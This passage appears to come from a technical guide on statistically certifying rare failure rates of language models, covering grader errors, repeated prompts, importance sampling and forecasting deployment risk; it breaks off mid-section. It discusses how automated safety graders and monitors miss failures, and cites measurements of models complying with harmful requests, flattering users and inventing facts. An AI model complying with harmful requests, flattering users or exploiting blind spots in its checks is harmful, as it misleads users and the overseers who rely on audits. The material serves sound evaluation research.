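Deployed models often run at several settings. If the auditor knows how common each one is, the simplest design is to draw a setting at random for each trial, with the same frequencies as in real use. Where possible, the auditor should draw prompts and settings as pairs, since people who want fiction may choose higher temperatures than people who want code. Each trial then has the same overall probability of failure, so the exact bound and the sequential tests work unchanged.

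This design bounds the average failure rate but gives a much looser bound for uncommon settings. Suppose 5% of requests use a temperature of 1.3. An audit of 2,995 clean answers would put the overall failure rate below 0.1%, but only about 150 of those answers would come from T = 1.3, so the upper bound at that temperature would be 2%.

If the mixture is unknown or likely to change, the auditor can test each setting separately and certify the model only if it passes at all of them. This needs no correction for multiple tests, because the auditor makes only one claim, that the rate at every setting is below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.1% and four settings, certification takes 4 × 2,995 = 11,980 clean answers. Each setting needs 2,995 different prompts, but the auditor can use the same set of prompts at every setting.

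The certificate would cover any mixture of the four settings but not the temperatures between them. Suppose a failing token has a probability of 25% at T = 1, one clean token has 30%, and 45 other clean tokens have 1% each. The failure rate is zero with greedy decoding and 25% at T = 1, but 40% at T = 0.5, because lowering the temperature shifts probability away from the 45 unlikely clean tokens before it does so for the failing token. Testing only greedy decoding and T = 1 would miss this higher rate.

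A developer can also make a model behave more consistently across decoding settings. The method in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* first checks whether the greedy answer begins with a refusal. If it does, the user gets that refusal at any temperature. Otherwise, the model samples normally. This would prevent rare failures on prompts that the model refuses when decoding greedily. It would not help when the greedy answer complies, so the auditor would still have to test those prompts at each setting.

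## Grader errors and repeated prompts

The binomial bound assumes that the grader labels every answer correctly and that every answer is an independent trial. Most audits break at least one of these assumptions. When the grader makes mistakes, the auditor's count no longer reliably matches the model's behaviour, and repeated prompts make a sample look much larger than it is.

### False flags

A grader's sensitivity is the probability that it flags a failure, and its specificity is the probability that it passes a clean answer. If the true failure rate is p, the grader flags answers at the rate

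r = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

Suppose a model fails once in 100,000 answers and the grader has 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. A million answers contain about ten failures, and the grader flags about nine of them. It also flags about 1,000 clean answers, so fewer than 1% of the flagged answers are failures.

With this grader, a model that never fails has only a 5% chance of passing an audit that requires 2,995 answers without a flag.

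People can remove the false flags by rechecking them, which in this example means reading about 1,009 answers instead of a million. If they confirm nine failures, the exact upper bound is 15.7 per million, or about 17 per million after allowing for failures the grader missed. Without the recheck, the bound would be about 1,180 per million. The reviewers should not know which answers the grader flagged, because seeing its verdict pulls human labels towards it. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the grader's verdict. Mixing in some unflagged answers helps to hide which ones were flagged.

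### Missed failures

Rechecking flagged answers does not catch the failures that the grader missed. Since the flagged rate is at least p × sensitivity, the auditor has to divide the bound from a clean audit by the sensitivity. With no flags in 300 answers, the bound rises from 0.99% to 1.10% if the sensitivity is 90%, and to 1.99% if it is 50%.

The sensitivity is itself an estimate. Suppose the grader caught 45 of 50 known failures. To keep 95% confidence overall, the auditor can allow a 2.5% risk of error in each of two exact bounds. The flagged rate is then below 1.22% and the sensitivity above 78.2%, so the failure rate is below 1.56%.

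Finding the 50 known failures is the hard part. If people read 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged answers and find no failures, missed failures could still make up as many as 1 in 1,000 answers. To support a lower bound, the auditor has to collect failures some other way, such as by jailbreaking the model, and assume that the grader catches naturally occurring failures at least as often as the collected ones.

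Without such a test, a clean result may be uninformative. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied the automated checks on a deployed food-ordering agent in *Catching One in Five*. The checks failed none of 100 conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the grading model wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125. But the software that issued the final verdict never read the model's scores or notes, and failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or broke a hard-coded rule. Catching none of 23 defects is compatible with a sensitivity of zero, in which case dividing by it gives no bound. An auditor should therefore run known failures through the whole pipeline, not just the grading model.

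### The Rogan–Gladen correction

An auditor who knows the grader's error rates can instead solve the formula for the flagged rate to find p:

p = (r + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen proposed this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language model graders. In the paper's simulations of an error-prone grader, 95% confidence intervals based on raw scores almost never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals did about 95% of the time.

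*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often different reviewers of a scientific paper made similar points. Its grader correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs of comments and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs. To include uncertainty about the grader in the confidence interval, the study resampled the papers and the grader's error rates together many times and recalculated the estimate each time.

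Three mistakes in 94 are compatible with a false-flag rate from 0.7% to 9%, so even if the flagged rate is 5%, every flag could be false. With very few labels, the correction can give impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* estimated specificity from only three labels, and three of its four corrected rates were below zero.

Lee and colleagues derive an approximate variance for the corrected estimate. In terms of failures, it is

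[r(1 − r)/n + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀] / (Se + Sp − 1)²,

where Se is the sensitivity, Sp the specificity, n the number of graded answers, and m₁ and m₀ the numbers of human-labelled failures and clean answers. When failures are rare, uncertainty about specificity is usually the main problem. If 1,000 clean answers give an estimated specificity of 99.9%, this term alone produces a standard error of 0.11 percentage points, more than 100 times a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. Reducing the error to the size of the rate itself would take about 12 million labelled answers, so rechecking 1,009 flags is far cheaper.

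Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the correction into a certification test. They calculate the flagged rate the grader would produce if the model failed exactly as often as the threshold allows. They then subtract a margin for uncertainty in the flagged rate, the sensitivity and the specificity, and certify the model if its flagged rate is below the result. The test had much less power than it would have with exactly known grader error rates.

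The margin is unreliable when the labelled set contains few failures. If the set contains five failures and the grader catches them all, the formula treats the grader's sensitivity as exactly 100%, although a grader with 60% sensitivity would catch all five 8% of the time. One of the paper's main examples used 100 human labels and a threshold of 25%. At a failure rate of 1%, 100 labels would contain only one failure on average.

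The auditor also needs to measure the grader's error rates on the model under audit. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large grade two models' answers to biology questions. The grader's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 for one model and 1.38 for the other, where random guessing would give 1. Fiedler found that correcting two models' scores with error rates measured on only one of them can produce a confident but wrong ranking.

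### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference corrects the flagged rate without estimating sensitivity and specificity separately. People label a random sample of the graded answers. The auditor takes the overall flagged rate, adds the failure rate people found in the sample, and subtracts the grader's flagged rate in the same sample. Suppose the grader flags 3% of 100,000 answers, and in a random sample of 1,000 answers, people find 10 failures and the grader flags 32. The estimate is 3% + 1% − 3.2% = 0.8%.

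A refinement called PPI++ puts a weight, λ, on the grader's contribution:

p = human rate in the sample + λ × (flagged rate overall − flagged rate in the sample).

Setting λ to 1 gives the basic method, and setting it to 0 ignores the grader. The method sets λ to make the variance small, so a poor grader has less influence. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) applied prediction-powered inference to rankings of models on three benchmarks. With human labels for 5% of the answers, the intervals had average coverage of about 89% to 95%.

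*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* recommends this kind of correction even when the grader agrees closely with people. In its simulations with numerical scores, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was "almost perfect" by several common measures. The paper's software requires at least 15 human labels.

The human-labelled sample has to be representative. Lee and colleagues show that the basic method becomes biased if failures are more or less common in the labelled set than in the audit. The Rogan–Gladen correction still works in that case, provided the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

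Neither method solves the problem of rare failures. If people and the grader both label all 1,000 sampled answers clean, the estimated correction is zero, but missed failures could still make up 0.3% of all answers.

### Two graders and three definitions

Larsen's grading data show how much two graders can differ on the same answers. Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku each labelled 35,005 answers as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table shows the failure rate from each grader's labels under two definitions of failure.

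| What counts as a failure | Graded by Llama 3.1 70B | Graded by Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.6% | 8.3% |
| Full or partial compliance | 13.0% | 19.6% |

The graders gave the same label to 89.1% of the answers. But because most answers were refusals, two graders who assigned labels at random in the same proportions would agree 71.2% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and here it is (0.891 − 0.712)/(1 − 0.712) = 0.62, which researchers conventionally call "substantial".

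The graders agreed much less often about failures. Of the 3,453 answers that at least one grader labelled as full compliance, both did so for only 41%. Haiku labelled 940 answers as full compliance that Llama labelled as refusals. No person labelled these answers, so neither grader's true sensitivity is known. If Haiku's labels were correct, Llama's sensitivity for full compliance would be 49%, and the auditor would have to double any bound from a clean audit graded by Llama.

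When Haiku graded two identical answers, its labels also differed in 0.4% of pairs from Llama 3.1 8B and 3.6% of pairs from Qwen 2.5 7B. Larsen had left Haiku's temperature at the default of 1, which probably contributed.

Broadwater shows how the definition of failure affects a comparison between models. GPT-4o mini graded 9,000 answers from each model at a temperature of zero. Each definition below includes everything in the one above it.

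| An answer is a failure if it | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS 20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| is harmful | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.25 |
| or does not explicitly refuse | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| or is gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Gemma fails more often than GPT-OSS under all three definitions, but the size of the gap depends on which kinds of failure count. Gemma often answered harmful requests without explicitly refusing, while GPT-OSS more often produced gibberish. The grader's instructions were to count even a safe, academic answer to a harmful request as a failure if it contained no explicit refusal. This rule may suit a company that wants clear refusals, but it would exaggerate the harm to users.

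Broadwater manually reviewed 100 random labels. Even if all 100 were correct, the grader's error rate could be as high as 3%, more than twice GPT-OSS's rate of harmful answers. Broadwater recommends a targeted check of the boundary between safe answers and missing refusals, where errors would matter most, but reports no results from such a check.

### A hundred prompts, a thousand times each

Suppose the labels are perfect, one prompt in 1,000 makes the model fail half the time, and the model never fails on any other prompt. The model's overall failure rate is then 0.05%. An auditor who sends 100 random prompts 1,000 times each has a 90% chance of drawing none of the bad prompts, and so of seeing 100,000 clean answers. Treating those answers as independent gives an upper bound of 0.003%, about one-seventeenth of the true rate.

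The auditor can get a valid bound by treating each prompt as a single trial. For a given failure rate, a clean audit is most likely if all the failures come from prompts that always fail, and repeating such a prompt adds no information after the first answer. The bound is therefore 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or 2.95%, however many times the auditor repeats each prompt. The repeats do support a different claim, that at most about 3% of prompts fail more than 1% of the time.

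If there are failures, the auditor can count the prompts that produced at least one and apply the exact bound to that count. The resulting upper limit on the failure rate per prompt also applies to the rate per response, because the chance that a single response to a prompt fails cannot exceed the chance that at least one of several does. In the Claude 2 example, this limit is 3.09%.

Counting prompts in this way is wasteful if many of them fail only occasionally. A sequential test can instead use y, the share of each prompt's answers that failed. To test a threshold of 1 in 1,000, the auditor multiplies the wealth by (1 − y)/0.999 after each prompt. The expected multiplier is at most 1 whenever the true rate is at or above the threshold, even if answers to the same prompt are strongly correlated. An audit with no failures still needs 2,995 prompts to reach a wealth of 20. With ten answers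 per prompt, a single failed answer adds only 105 prompts to the audit, whereas with one answer per prompt it would reduce the wealth to zero.

### The design effect

Statisticians describe answers to the same prompt as a cluster. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains the standard way to measure how much precision clustering costs. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between clusters. With m answers per prompt, the variance of the estimated failure rate is larger than for independent answers by a factor called the design effect,

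1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the effective sample size. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, ρ was 0.258 with about 20 answers per prompt. The design effect was 5.9, so 2,400 answers were equivalent to 407 independent ones.

Different questions can also form a cluster. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that allowing for clustering tripled the standard error on a reading test with several questions per passage. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) therefore treats each prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one unit. It warns that ignoring the clusters is a hard mistake to notice, because it makes the confidence interval too narrow without changing the estimate.

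Grading the same answer repeatedly has the same limitation. On one benchmark in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of one item by the same model were worth between 1.1 and 1.8 independent ratings. A majority vote among them would therefore remove few of the grader's errors.

The design effect is less useful after a clean audit, because a sample without failures contains no information about ρ. Kaur also warns against putting the effective sample size into the exact bound, since the design effect describes only the variance. The beta-binomial model avoids this problem but requires an assumption about how failure rates vary across prompts, and the bound depends heavily on it. For 100 prompts with 1,000 clean answers each, the bounds are:

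| Assumption | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| All answers are independent | 0.003% |
| Per-prompt rates follow a beta distribution, ρ = 0.5 | 0.40% |
| Bad prompts fail half the time, others never (ρ ≈ 0.5) | 1.48% |
| None | 2.95% |

The two middle rows have almost the same correlation, but their bounds differ by a factor of nearly four. The beta distribution includes many prompts with small failure rates, which 1,000 repeats would probably reveal. An auditor with no evidence about the shape of the distribution should report the bound in the last row.

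### Dividing the budget between prompts and repeats

If the total number of answers is fixed and adding new prompts takes no extra resources, the best plan is to collect one answer per prompt. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives this from the variance formula. For a fixed total, more repeats mean fewer prompts, which increases the data noise without reducing the prediction noise.

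Repeats become worthwhile when new prompts are expensive, for example because experts have to write them. A standard result from survey sampling gives the number of answers per prompt that minimises the variance for a given cost:

m = √[(cost of a new prompt / cost of another answer) × (1 − ρ)/ρ].

If a new prompt costs 100 times as much as another answer to an existing prompt and ρ is 0.5, the auditor should collect ten answers per prompt. Repeating prompts can reduce the variance only so far. In Miller's example, where per-prompt rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a second answer to each prompt cuts the variance by a third, and even unlimited repeats cut it by at most two-thirds.

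When only a fixed list of prompts matters, the auditor can give more repeats to prompts with more variable results. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) proposes a small pilot run, followed by extra answers in proportion to each prompt's estimated standard deviation. This can miss rare failures. A prompt that fails 1% of the time has a 90% chance of producing ten clean answers in the pilot. Its estimated standard deviation would then be zero, so it would get no more answers. Setting a minimum number of further answers for every prompt would prevent this. The auditor also needs repeats to estimate per-prompt rates, for example to predict how the worst prompts will behave in deployment.

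### Error bars for small evaluations

Miller recommends calculating standard errors from the central limit theorem and adjusting them for clusters where necessary. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that this method works poorly in samples of up to a few hundred. In their simulations with 100 independent questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Adjusting for clusters did not fix the problem.

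For independent questions, they recommend either a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior or the Wilson interval, an approximation that keeps a nonzero width when there are no failures. They consider the exact method too conservative. For clustered questions, they favour a Bayesian model that gives each cluster its own success rate.

For rare failures, the exact method is still safer than Wilson's. After 300 clean answers, the two methods have similar upper limits, 1.22% for the exact method and 1.26% for Wilson's. But after one failure in 300, the Wilson interval starts at 0.059%, compared with 0.008% for the exact interval. If the true rate is 0.05%, the Wilson interval excludes it whenever the audit finds a failure, which happens 14% of the time. This problem would hardly show in Bowyer and colleagues' results, because they averaged over true rates spread evenly from 0 to 1.

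*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* advises against bootstrap intervals for evaluations with fewer than 100 items, and its software reports no statistics for fewer than 15. Miller suggests publishing the number of clusters next to the number of questions, and Kaur's reporting template adds the number of answers per prompt and their correlation. If the auditor also publishes the number of failures and answers for each prompt, readers can calculate whichever of these bounds they need.

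## Estimating rates too low to sample directly: importance sampling

Measuring a failure rate takes far more answers than ruling one out. In a direct sample of n answers, the relative error of the estimate, meaning its standard error divided by the true rate p, is

√[(1 − p)/(np)].

An auditor can rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 after 29,956 answers without a failure. Measuring that rate with a relative error of 10% takes about a million answers, which would contain about 100 failures. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate that a rate of one in a billion would require about 100 billion answers.

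Importance sampling reduces the number of samples needed to estimate a low failure rate. The auditor samples answers from a proposal, which is a version of the audited model shifted towards failure, and weights each failure to correct for the shift. The same reweighting can turn a result measured at one temperature into an estimate for another. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate per-prompt failure rates.

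### From the proposal back to the audited model

Let P(y) be the probability that the audited model gives answer y to a fixed prompt, and S(y) the probability that the proposal gives it. Let h(y) be 1 if y is a failure and 0 if it is clean. The auditor draws n answers from the proposal and calculates

estimate = (1/n) × Σ h(yᵢ) × P(yᵢ)/S(yᵢ).

The ratio P(y)/S(y) is the weight of the answer. To find the expected value of one term, multiply the term for each possible answer by that answer's probability under the proposal, then add up the results:

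Σ S(y) × h(y) × P(y)/S(y) = Σ P(y) × h(y).

S(y) cancels, and the right-hand side is the audited model's failure rate on that prompt. The estimate is therefore unbiased, provided the proposal can produce every failure that the audited model can.

Suppose the audited model fails once in 10,000 answers, and the proposal makes every failing answer 2,000 times as likely, so that 20% of the proposal's answers are failures. Each failure then has a weight of 1/2,000. If 1,000 answers from the proposal contain 200 failures, the estimate is (200 × 1/2,000)/1,000, which is 1 in 10,000. Its relative error is 6.3%. Direct sampling would need 2.5 million answers to reach the same relative error.

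Real proposals save much less because they don't make every failure more likely by the same factor. Yang and colleagues split the squared relative error into two parts, which in this notation give

[(1 − s) + D]/(ns),

where s is the proposal's failure rate and D is the variance of the failures' weights divided by the square of their average. In the example, D is zero. Shifting the proposal further usually raises s, but it can also raise D.

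As with reweighting between temperatures, long answers make D hard to control because each weight is a product of one ratio per token. Angell and colleagues limit this effect by sampling only the first few tokens from the proposal. The rest come from the audited model, so their ratios are all 1.

### Five models and 313 requests

Angell and colleagues tested the method on the same 313 harmful requests and five open models that they used to compare greedy with repeated sampling. For each request, the reference was the failure rate in 10,000 answers sampled directly at a temperature of 1. For each model, they used a tenth of the requests to choose one proposal, then drew 1,000 answers per request from it. Most of the estimates were close to the references. Angell and colleagues report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer answers overall than direct sampling, and that 500 answers are enough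 to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000.

The references are too imprecise to show how accurate those low estimates are. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a reference sample of 10,000 answers contains one failure on average, so its relative error is 100%. If a request produces exactly one failure in 10,000 answers, the 95% interval for its failure rate is 2.5 to 557 per million. An importance-sampling estimate that matches such a reference may still be wrong by a large factor.

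The comparison also leaves out every request whose reference was zero, which is 82% of the requests for Olmo 3 7B and 73% for Phi-4. These are probably the requests with the lowest failure rates, where direct sampling is least useful. Some of the remaining references are too high, because a request stays in the comparison only if it produced at least one failure. A request with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of producing a failure in 10,000 answers, and its reference would then be at least ten times the true rate.

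A separate experiment gives better evidence that high estimates indicate higher failure rates. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 paraphrase 309 of the requests 25 times each and estimated the failure rate for every version. For 100 requests, they then directly sampled 100 answers to the original and 100 to the paraphrase with the highest estimate. The share of requests that produced at least one failure was higher with the paraphrase than with the original, rising from 11% to 61% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

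They also estimated how often Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B flatter users or invent facts. They used 20 leading questions for each behaviour, including one about the mating habits of the nonexistent Pacific tree octopus. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size. It helped more with flattery, which was rarer than invented facts on these questions, because direct sampling already yields plenty of cases when a failure is common.

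### A kind of failure that the proposal misses

Suppose a model can fail in two ways, and the proposal makes only one of them more likely. For example, a proposal shifted towards open compliance might rarely produce answers that begin with a warning and then give the help anyway.

| Kind of answer | Audited model | Proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure A | 0.01% | 20% | 0.0005 |
| Failure B | 0.09% | 0.001% | 90 |
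| Clean | 99.9% | 79.999% | 1.25 |

The model's true failure rate is 0.1%. In 1,000 answers from the proposal, failure B has a 99% chance of never appearing. The estimate is then about 0.01%, ten times too low, and its 95% interval of roughly 0.009% to 0.011% makes it look precise. In most of the remaining 1% of audits, failure B appears once and adds 9 percentage points to the estimate. The estimate averages to exactly the true rate over all audits, even though almost every audit is badly wrong. Sampling 1,000 answers directly from the model would give a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure.

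Extremely low estimates need care. For one request, Angell and colleagues estimated Phi-4's failure rate at 5 in a trillion, while the worst paraphrase had an estimated rate of 0.15%. An estimate that low means the audited model would almost never have written the failures the proposal produced, but it gives little information about other failures.

Yang and colleagues tested importance sampling on events whose true probabilities they could calculate accurately, such as GPT-2 Small using a particular word. Their results suggest that events that can happen in more ways are harder to estimate with this method. When the event was three words appearing in a fixed order, importance sampling needed 1,152 answers to bring 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the true probability, while direct sampling needed 2.4 million, a 2,090-fold difference. When the same words could appear in any order,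 importance sampling needed 4,096 answers and direct sampling about 805,000, a 196-fold difference. Including the training of the proposal reduced these advantages to 35-fold and 11-fold.

The results were better for single words, including some with probabilities as low as one in a billion. For GPT-2 Small and events rarer than one in ten million, 95% of estimates from 128 answers fell within a factor of about 15 of the true probability in a typical case. Training each proposal took another 38,400 answers.

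They also warn that relative squared error, a standard measure of accuracy, can give a better score to a method that misses failures. An estimate of zero has an error of 1 on this measure, while an estimate ten times too high has an error of 81. In one of their comparisons, the event with the worst underestimates appeared to have the greatest improvement over direct sampling.

### Weight diagnostics and mixtures

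An auditor can check the weights for signs of trouble. The usual diagnostic is the effective sample size,

(Σw)²/Σw²,

which equals the number of answers if all the weights are the same and approaches 1 if a single answer dominates. The average weight of all the answers, clean ones included, should also be close to 1.

Failing either check is a good reason to distrust the estimate, but passing both is only weak evidence that it is accurate. The example passes both even when failure B doesn't appear in the sample. The effective sample size is about 800 out of 1,000, and among the 200 failures it is the full 200 because their weights are equal. The average weight is about 0.999, and random variation alone would move it by about 0.016 from its expected value of 1. Yang and colleagues use the effective sample size to tune their proposals, but caution that it can stay high even when a proposal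 covers unobserved failures very badly.

Mixing the two models gives some protection. If the auditor draws a share α of the answers from the audited model and the rest from the proposal, the mixture produces every answer with probability at least α × P(y), so no weight exceeds 1/α. In the example, a 10% share lowers the largest weight from 90 to 9, but the auditor still has a 91% chance of missing failure B. A 50% share reduces that chance to 63%.

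Angell and colleagues mix the two models at each token instead of choosing one for the whole answer. The proposal can then produce every answer, but the limit on the weights grows exponentially with the number of mixed tokens. With equal shares and ten mixed tokens, a weight could be as high as 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

### A valid lower bound and a conditional upper bound

Importance sampling can give a guaranteed lower bound even if the proposal misses some failures. The estimate is never negative and is right on average, so it reaches 20 times the true rate at most 5% of the time. One-twentieth of the estimate is therefore a valid 95% lower bound. For example, an estimate of 1 in 10,000 gives a lower bound of 5 per million.

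A betting test gives a much better lower bound. To test the null hypothesis that the failure rate is at most p₀, the auditor multiplies the wealth after each answer by

1 + λ(hw − p₀),

where w is the answer's weight and λ is a bet between 0 and 1/p₀. The expected multiplier is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, however large the weights may be. In the first example, well-chosen bets fixed in advance would put the lower bound at about 85 per million, close to the true rate of 100.

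Certification requires an upper bound, which is much harder to defend. The auditor has to know that no failure has a large weight, including failures that never appeared in the sample. If the proposal makes every possible failure at least 100 times as likely, then 300 clean answers from the proposal put its own failure rate below 0.99% and the audited model's below 0.0099%. But the auditor can't establish that 100-fold minimum from the sample, because some possible failures may be missing from it.

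Without such an assumption, only the answers drawn from the audited model can reveal a kind of failure that the proposal never produces. If 100 of 1,000 answers come from the audited model and none of the 1,000 fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3%, compared with 0.3% if all 1,000 had come from the audited model. Importance sampling can therefore find failures and estimate their rate with fewer answers, but it doesn't reduce the number needed to certify an upper bound without assumptions.

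### Token probabilities and false flags

To calculate an importance weight, the auditor needs the probability of every token in the answer under both models, at the decoding setting being audited. Many commercial APIs don't provide these probabilities. Angell and colleagues also need the model's parameters to build their proposals, although they suggest that future methods might need only the token probabilities and the ability to write the start of an answer. For now, an outside auditor usually can't use this method on a closed model, though its developer can.

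Importance sampling also magnifies some grader errors. In the first example, a real failure has a weight of 0.0005 and a clean answer has a weight of 1.25. If the grader wrongly flags one clean answer in 1,000, the estimate rises from 0.01% to about 0.135%. Each false flag counts as much as 2,500 real failures, so auditors should recheck the flagged answers with the largest weights first.

### Reweighting prompts instead of answers

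The auditor can avoid using token probabilities by changing how prompts are chosen and leaving the model unchanged. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, did this with arithmetic word problems whose names and numbers they could vary. They found failures clustered on particular values. For one template, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7.

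The method begins with random problems and, over ten rounds, shifts towards values that often cause failures. Each problem's weight is its original probability divided by its new one. The auditor knows both probabilities, so the method works through a text-only API. The final mixture keeps 10% to 50% of the original distribution, which caps the weights at 10 if it keeps 10% and at 2 if it keeps 50%.

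The method produces an estimate with an approximate 99% confidence interval. A failure here is a wrong majority vote among 4 to 24 answers, and each vote counts as one trial however many answers it uses. The largest saving in trials was 156-fold, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template. The median saving was 4.6-fold across the 17 model-template pairs with failures at the largest number of votes, with 10% of the original distribution in the mixture.

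The intervals rely on a bell-curve approximation, so they can miss a cluster of failures, as in the two-failure example. Kim and colleagues checked them against reference rates and reported only the settings in which at least 98 of 100 intervals contained the reference rate. An auditor without a reference rate couldn't select settings this way. The votes in these checks also came from stored pools of 16 to 40 answers per problem, not from fresh answers.

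"Five nines" means a success rate of 99.999%, or a failure rate of 0.001%, but most of the failure rates they highlight are between 0.01% and 0.1%. Their bound beyond five nines, 5.3 failures per million, is the exact binomial bound for pairs with no failures in a million trials, and importance sampling did not lower it.

### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), avoid importance weights by fitting a trend. They blend the token scores of Qwen 3 4B with those of a less safe variant in various proportions and measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request. The logarithm of this rate falls roughly in a straight line as the original model's share of the blend rises, so they extend the line to a share of 100%. For example, if the rate is 10% at a share of 50% and 1% at a share of 75%, the predicted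 rate for the original model is 0.1%.

They tested the method on requests with which the original model had not complied in 100 attempts. The goal was to identify those with at least one success in 100,000. The method sorted the requests as well as direct sampling did with up to 30 times as many answers. But the score depends only on the order of the estimates, so it would be the same if every estimate were 100 times too high.

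The method gives a point estimate with no guarantee. Each blend gets at most 100 answers in the final fit, so the lowest nonzero rate it can measure is 1%, and predicting a rate of 1 in 100,000 requires extrapolating the line to a rate at least 1,000 times lower than any nonzero rate observed. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the straight-line pattern may not hold elsewhere. Their method beat importance sampling, but they used the less safe variant itself as the proposal, without the tuning and mixing that Angell and colleagues recommend.

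### Splitting a rare event into steps

Wu and Hilton (2024) studied an earlier version of the problem, estimating how often a model that always picks the most likely next token would pick a particular rare one when given random prompts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* reports that their importance-sampling methods often found no prompt that triggered the rarest tokens and so gave estimates of zero. Another of their methods splits the model's internal activations into two components and recombines them as if they were independent, which tends to make the estimates too high.

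The paper's alternative is multilevel splitting, which needs a score for how close the model is to failing. The sampler keeps the highest-scoring cases, copies and varies them, and repeats this at a higher threshold. If 10% of the cases at each stage pass, and there are six thresholds, the estimated probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Splitting gives an unbiased estimate in its ideal form, but here the sampler works on a fitted approximation of the model's activations, so an error in the fit can bias the result.

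The estimate can also depend heavily on the score. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) compares scores based on different layers of a model, and its average estimates in one set of tests range from 50 to 124 per million. A poor search may find nothing. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) samples unusual answers with a random search guided by a score. When Yang and colleagues tried this method on their single-word events, it found none with probabilities below about 1 in 100,000. All of these methods produce estimates, not guaranteed bounds.

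### Adding up harmful branches

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* gives a lower bound on the failure rate without random sampling. Its algorithm explores the tree of possible answers to a prompt, starting with the branches that look most harmful. When a partial answer counts as harmful, the algorithm adds the exact probability of that branch to a running total. Unexplored branches can only add to this total, so it never exceeds the true failure rate. The method requires token probabilities. Its bound holds with certainty instead of 95% confidence, provided an answer that has become harmful stays harmful whatever follows.

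In the paper's first three experiments, an answer counted as harmful if it contained any of a few listed words, so even a warning that mentioned one would count. For a request to Llama 3.2 3B about making an explosive, the lower bound on the rate of harmful answers at a temperature of 1 was 425 per billion. For a similar request to Phi-4, the bound was about 2 in 100 trillion, too low to be of much practical use.

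The paper's upper bounds, 5.2% for Llama and 26% for Phi-4, come from ordinary direct sampling. They are this high because the budget of 1,000 tokens allowed only about 70 complete answers from Llama and 12 from Phi-4. Llama's upper bound is more than 100,000 times its lower bound, and the true rate could lie anywhere between them. Exploring more branches could raise the lower bound, but lowering the upper bound would take more direct answers.

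## Predicting failures in deployment from a small evaluation

Importance sampling can estimate how often a model fails on one prompt. After release, users send millions of prompts that no auditor has tried, and a few of them may be far riskier than anything in the evaluation. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, measure the failure rate on each prompt in a small evaluation and extrapolate from the highest rates to forecast the risk from untested prompts.

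### Three measures of risk at scale

Suppose a deployment consists of 10,000 prompts, and the model answers each one once:

| Number of prompts | Per-prompt rate | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.60 |
| 9 | 5% | 0.45 |
| 90 | 0.1% | 0.09 |
| 9,900 | 1 in a million | 0.01 |

The ten riskiest prompts account for 91% of the expected failures, but an evaluation of 100 randomly chosen prompts has a 90% chance of including none of the ten.

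Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities:

- Worst-query risk is the highest per-prompt rate among the deployment's prompts, which is 60% here.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose rate exceeds a chosen threshold. It is 0.01% for a threshold of 50% and 0.1% for a threshold of 1%.
- Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one failure when the model answers every prompt once, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). Here it is 77%.

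The measures can differ widely for the same model. If a model fails 0.1% of the time on every prompt, its worst-query risk is only 0.1% and its behaviour frequency above 1% is zero, but its aggregate risk over 10,000 prompts is more than 99.99%.

### Extrapolating from the ten highest scores

The forecast has five steps:

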